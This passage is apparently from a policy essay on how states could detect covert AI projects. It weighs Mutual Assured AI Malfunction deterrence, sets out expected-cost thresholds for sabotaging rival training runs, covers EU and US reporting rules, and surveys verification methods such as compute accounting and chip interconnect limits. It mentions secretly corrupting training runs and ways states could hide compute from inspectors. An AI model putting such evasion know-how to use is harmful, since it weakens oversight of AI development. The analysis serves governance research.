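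Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority among the eight measures he lists against covert projects. His model is a US program that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties collected. The program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand access to any site in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so.

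Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose large projects than small ones. If each person on a project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with ten people would have about a 10% chance. An observer who initially gave each project a 10% chance of existing should, after a year without a report, lower that to 3.9% for the larger project and 9.1% for the smaller one.

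## Sabotage threats, false alarms and declared training runs

A government that has searched for a rival's secret AI project and found nothing may still think there is a 4% or 9% chance that one exists. Whether it should act on such a low probability depends on what it could lose by acting and by waiting. Some strategists expect governments to attack each other's data centers based on judgments like these, and a few think that threatening to do so would help keep the peace.

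### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of one could destroy them all. Rivals would fear for their survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

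A government's sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings. The government might then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model was disappointing, which the developer could mistake for bad luck because training is unpredictable. It would then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, then missiles, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

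For a threat of sabotage to deter a rival, a government has to find the rival's project, judge how advanced it is, and tell it apart from a data center that runs consumer services. The clearest trigger for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research that no longer needs people. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. In satellite images, however, a data center running these copies would look like any other busy data center.

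Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that governments would need better evidence. They want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which they compare to flights under the Open Skies Treaty. Countries in that treaty let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that an AI inspector could read a developer's code and report only whether the developer was following the rules, though they call this speculative.

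Some of their other advice would change what outsiders can infer from a data center. They want large data centers built in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city, and they want states to agree not to fortify them. If builders followed this advice, a remote location would be even weaker evidence of a dangerous project than it is now, while a fortified site would look much more suspicious. But a builder might fortify a site only because it believed its rivals' threats. Iran gave a similar reason for building its enrichment plant inside a mountain.

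### What rivals could observe

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that governments would often get these judgments wrong. In one of his examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing program. The United States sees the stockpile, wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead, and sabotages the program, and China may retaliate. In the opposite case, US spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence first.

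Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to Arnold and other critics a month later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both essays appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. In their view, intelligence agencies will spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks anyway, so it is better to have agreed steps, talks and inspections. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to be more accepting of sabotage as self-defense, which could make attacks on innocent projects more common.

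The first of four problems Arnold identifies with observation is that chips, data centers and compute are unreliable measures of progress, because new algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek's success. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Their size and heat help a rival find the project, but don't reveal much about how advanced it is.

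An essay for West Point's Modern War Institute contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test. British and American weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, but some senior officials in Washington still did not believe the test had happened. Nobody is likely to have an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence.

Arnold's second problem is that a developer might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections are right, rivals would have time to investigate, but a government that feared a breakthrough within days might attack first.

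The third problem is that frontier research is spread across many organizations, including at least a dozen in the United States, many with several sites. This is less serious if only a few sites have enough compute for a large recursion, as the reply's point about hardware implies. It would be more serious if developers learned to spread the work across many small clusters.

The fourth problem is spying itself. A spy who can see how far a developer has progressed can probably also steal its methods, so a government may treat monitoring as theft. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states will spy regardless, but that removes neither the risk of theft nor the incentive to mislead. If rivals expect disinformation, even accurate evidence of slow progress will reassure them less.

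### Red lines and credible threats

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against the conditions that deterrence usually needs. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher also works. The essay, by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions:

1. The rival can't do what the deterring state fears without crossing a red line.
2. The deterring state can tell when the rival has crossed it.
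3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is believably able to carry out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's greatest difficulty. Developers can hand over their research to AI gradually, so there may be no single step that clearly crosses it. For example, Claude leads a rising share of Anthropic's research, still under human supervision. A rival that waits for fully autonomous research before acting would also be acting very late.

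He also finds the plan for inspections circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs the inspections to know when sabotage is justified. It could avoid this by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be much more like blackmail.

The threat of sabotage might not be strong enough either. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them, though he acknowledges the sample is limited.

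Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* finds that MAIM lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event that the victim can see coming and trace to its source. Nuclear forces can survive a first strike, and their retaliation is very likely to succeed. A gradual advance in AI includes no such unmistakable event, and sabotage may fail. The threat of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

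Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison is mistaken because MAIM relies on preventing a project rather than retaliating for an attack. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. This answers some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, but it makes observation more important, because a government that acts preventively has to forecast what its rival will do instead of waiting to be attacked.

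They reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. Nobody knows exactly how damaging a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. But a company that lets AI take over more of its research may not know that a foreign government considers this an attack, whereas a country that attacks a power grid knows it is doing so.

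Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that continues its project. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and if it protected its project while refusing to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That conclusion is too strong, because a threatened government has an obvious defensive reason to protect its data centers and may refuse to negotiate to avoid rewarding threats. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would protect its AI projects, threaten massive retaliation and make its progress hard to judge. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

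Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. A rival could monitor these steps more easily and would have more time to respond. But ordinary businesses would cross this line too. Unless an agreement had already banned such data centers, a government enforcing the line would be attacking builders for a step that is as consistent with commercial service as with a dangerous project.

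### When a suspicion would justify an attack

A government deciding whether to sabotage a project has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real threat. A simple calculation shows how these harms determine how sure the government should be before it acts.

Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous, L the loss if it succeeds, and s the chance that sabotage would stop it. Let A be the cost of attacking, including retaliation, whether or not the project is dangerous. Waiting costs p × L on average. Attacking costs A, plus p × (1 − s) × L for the times when the project is dangerous and the sabotage fails. Attacking is therefore cheaper on average if:

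p > A / (s × L)

The costs in this table are invented and have no particular unit.

| | Cost of attacking (A) | Loss from a miss (L) | Chance sabotage works (s) | Attack if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable sabotage** | 10 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| **Unreliable sabotage** | 10 | 100 | 50% | 20% |
| **Unreliable sabotage, survival at stake** | 10 | 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| **Unreliable sabotage, severe retaliation** | 60 | 100 | 50% | Never |

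In the first case, a government with accurate estimates that attacked when its estimate was just over 10% would be wrong almost nine times out of ten. It would still be following the formula, because it thinks a miss is ten times as bad as an attack.

The third case is the most worrying, and it is close to how supporters of MAIM describe the stakes. A government that began with a 10% suspicion would be far above the 2% threshold, so it would attack without any evidence. It would still attack if it ran a search with an 80% chance of finding a hidden site and found nothing, because the probability would fall only to 2.2%. An observer who believes the stakes are this high needs very good evidence of innocence to hold back, and that is much harder to get than evidence of a large building.

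Small errors in interpretation can also decide whether a government attacks. In the earlier example, two observers assessed the same chip stockpile. The one who overlooked a chip shortage put the probability of a dangerous project at 40%, while the one who accounted for the shortage put it at 12%. If the threshold for attacking were 20%, the first would attack and the second would wait. Observers of Arnold's cloud program could disagree in the same way.

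A government can usually investigate before deciding whether to attack. Suppose it has reliable sabotage, as in the first row, and thinks there is a 15% chance that the project is dangerous. Attacking now means a loss of 10, and doing nothing means an expected loss of 15. Suppose also that an investigation would settle the question with almost no loss of its own, but that a dangerous project would have a 20% chance of succeeding before the investigation ended. Otherwise, the government could still attack in time. Investigating first then means an expected loss of 15% × (80% × 10 + 20% × 100), or 4.2. It remains the best choice unless the chance of being too late is above about 63%. The disagreement over whether a recursion would take days or months is so important because the speed affects that chance.

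The calculation leaves out how rivals might react. If they know that a government attacks on weak suspicions, they may hide more of their work or attack first. The calculation also ignores the possibility that the government's estimates are less accurate than it thinks. In 2002, most US intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, and they were wrong.

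### Advance notice of large training runs

Governments can reduce both kinds of error by asking builders to declare what they are doing, as the European Union already requires of some AI developers. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a "systemic risk," such as serious harm to public health or security. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes this threshold or the developer learns that it will.

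The second part of that rule can require notice before training is complete. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a large training run takes considerable planning and the developer has to set aside compute in advance, so it should estimate the total before the main run starts and notify the Commission if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep checking, because later training can push the total over. The notice gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and how the developer calculated it. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it still has to notify the Commission.

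The Commission can fine developers that don't comply, and it has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. It can also classify a model that nobody told it about.

The rule has limits as a warning system. It applies to developers that put a model on the European market, so a government could train one for its own use without declaring it. The notices go to the Commission, which publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk but has to protect trade secrets. Washington and Beijing do not automatically learn about each other's plans. Developers must notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks, but a large cluster could finish training before the notice arrived. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^25 operations in about six hours, and Huawei's Horinger campus could do so in less than four days if its chips worked together.

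The United States briefly had a similar requirement. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report on their most powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the start of reporting on safety tests in January 2024. That September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed regular reporting on both advanced models and large computing clusters. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

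American rules now concentrate on later stages. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives would make developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The White House has also worked on a voluntary framework for testing models before release, according to Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026). These measures may help the public learn what a finished model can do, but they are much less useful for learning that a developer is about to train one.

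Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials could then track the growth of automated research, the activity that worries supporters of MAIM, without having to infer it from electricity use.

### What an undeclared run would show

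A rule requiring developers to declare training runs makes a missing declaration informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer discovers a large training run and thinks there is a 10% chance that it belongs to a dangerous project. Without a rule, the observer learns nothing from the lack of a declaration. Now suppose a rule exists, and 95% of harmless runs comply with it, compared with 40% of dangerous ones. Dangerous runs are then 12 times as likely as harmless ones to go undeclared (60% compared with 5%), so if the run is undeclared, the probability that the project is dangerous rises to 57%. If the developer did declare the run, the probability falls to 4.5%.

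The rule has this effect only if most innocent developers follow it. If half of them failed to declare their runs, finding an undeclared one would raise the probability only to about 12%. Developers might forget, misjudge how much compute they needed, or disagree about whether several rounds of training count as one run. Armed forces might refuse to declare anything. Reminders, an easily calculated threshold and a chance to correct mistakes would therefore make violations more informative and treat developers more fairly.

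A declaration also doesn't prove that a project is harmless, because a government with a dangerous project could declare its training run as an ordinary commercial one. But the declaration would make the project harder to hide later, because inspectors would know where to look and could compare the government's statements with what they found.

### Ways to check a declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 study led by Mauricio Baker of RAND, proposes six largely independent ways for inspectors to check both that developers used their declared compute as they said and that nobody is hiding undeclared compute.

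| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Features inside the chips** | Chips keep secure records of their work | Inspectors may not trust the chips or their makers |
| **Network taps** | Devices copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Nobody has tested the strongest versions, and some need new hardware |
| **Sensors** | Meters measure power or other signals, and inspectors rerun part of the work | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
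| **Whistleblower programs** | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | People may lie successfully |
| **National intelligence** | Governments use their own spies and intercepts | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to cheat the first three methods until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

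*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains how inspectors could combine such evidence through compute accounting. They count a site's chips, confirm what most of them were doing, and check whether the remaining chip time is enough for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^23 operations at 40% of peak speed, far below the European threshold of 10^25. But 35 such sites would have enough unexplained time between them to reach that threshold, if a developer could train one model across all of them.

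One way to prevent this is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer customers' questions, which requires little data to pass in or out, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the developer's code.

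Simple physical inspections could also begin immediately, with inspectors counting the chips and cameras checking that none leave. Later, inspectors could verify roughly where a chip is by timing its responses to signals from computers in known places, provided nobody can steal the secret key that identifies the chip. Most of the more advanced methods still need years of work, so governments that want an agreement sooner would have to let foreign inspectors see more than they might like.

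### How better monitoring can prevent an agreement

Daley argues that how much inspectors can see is itself a major obstacle. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing.

To check a declared training run, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network traffic and records of how heavily the site was used. The same information could reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its compute, which sites do military work and how a leading developer organizes its research. A rival could combine it with satellite images and hiring records, and analyze it again years later with better AI.

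Better technology helps both inspectors and spies. Suppose one government insists on at least an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run, and the other will accept at most a 30% chance that its research plans are exposed. Weekly reports give an 80% chance of detection and a 25% chance of exposure, so the two can agree. Better software then raises the chance of detection to 90% and the chance of exposure to 50%. The second government will now provide only monthly reports, which lower the chance of detection to 70% and the chance of exposure to 30%. The first government won't accept 70%, so the agreement fails even though monitoring technology has improved.

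Better monitoring does not always narrow the room for agreement. If the new software gave monthly reports an 85% chance of detection, the two governments could agree while sharing less than before. Daley claims only that narrowing can happen, and he has no measurements of how often it would. He proposes testing monitoring systems for what they leak as well as what they detect, and giving the inspected side a way to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced such leaks in a few narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state.

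A study of past arms control agreements, published in Uppsala University's AMC Insights (2026), gives some support for starting with less intrusive checks. It found that oversight often increases with the risk a weapon poses, but suggests that AI agreements could more easily add checks than make each one more intrusive.

The two governments also have to want an agreement. Daley acknowledges that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy suspects a similar problem with China, which it argues would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tries to catch up.

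Even willing governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and they can't settle that by measurement. Opponents of an agreement can always describe some way to cheat. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, American skeptics pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but people disagreed about how practical it would be. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed those inspections.
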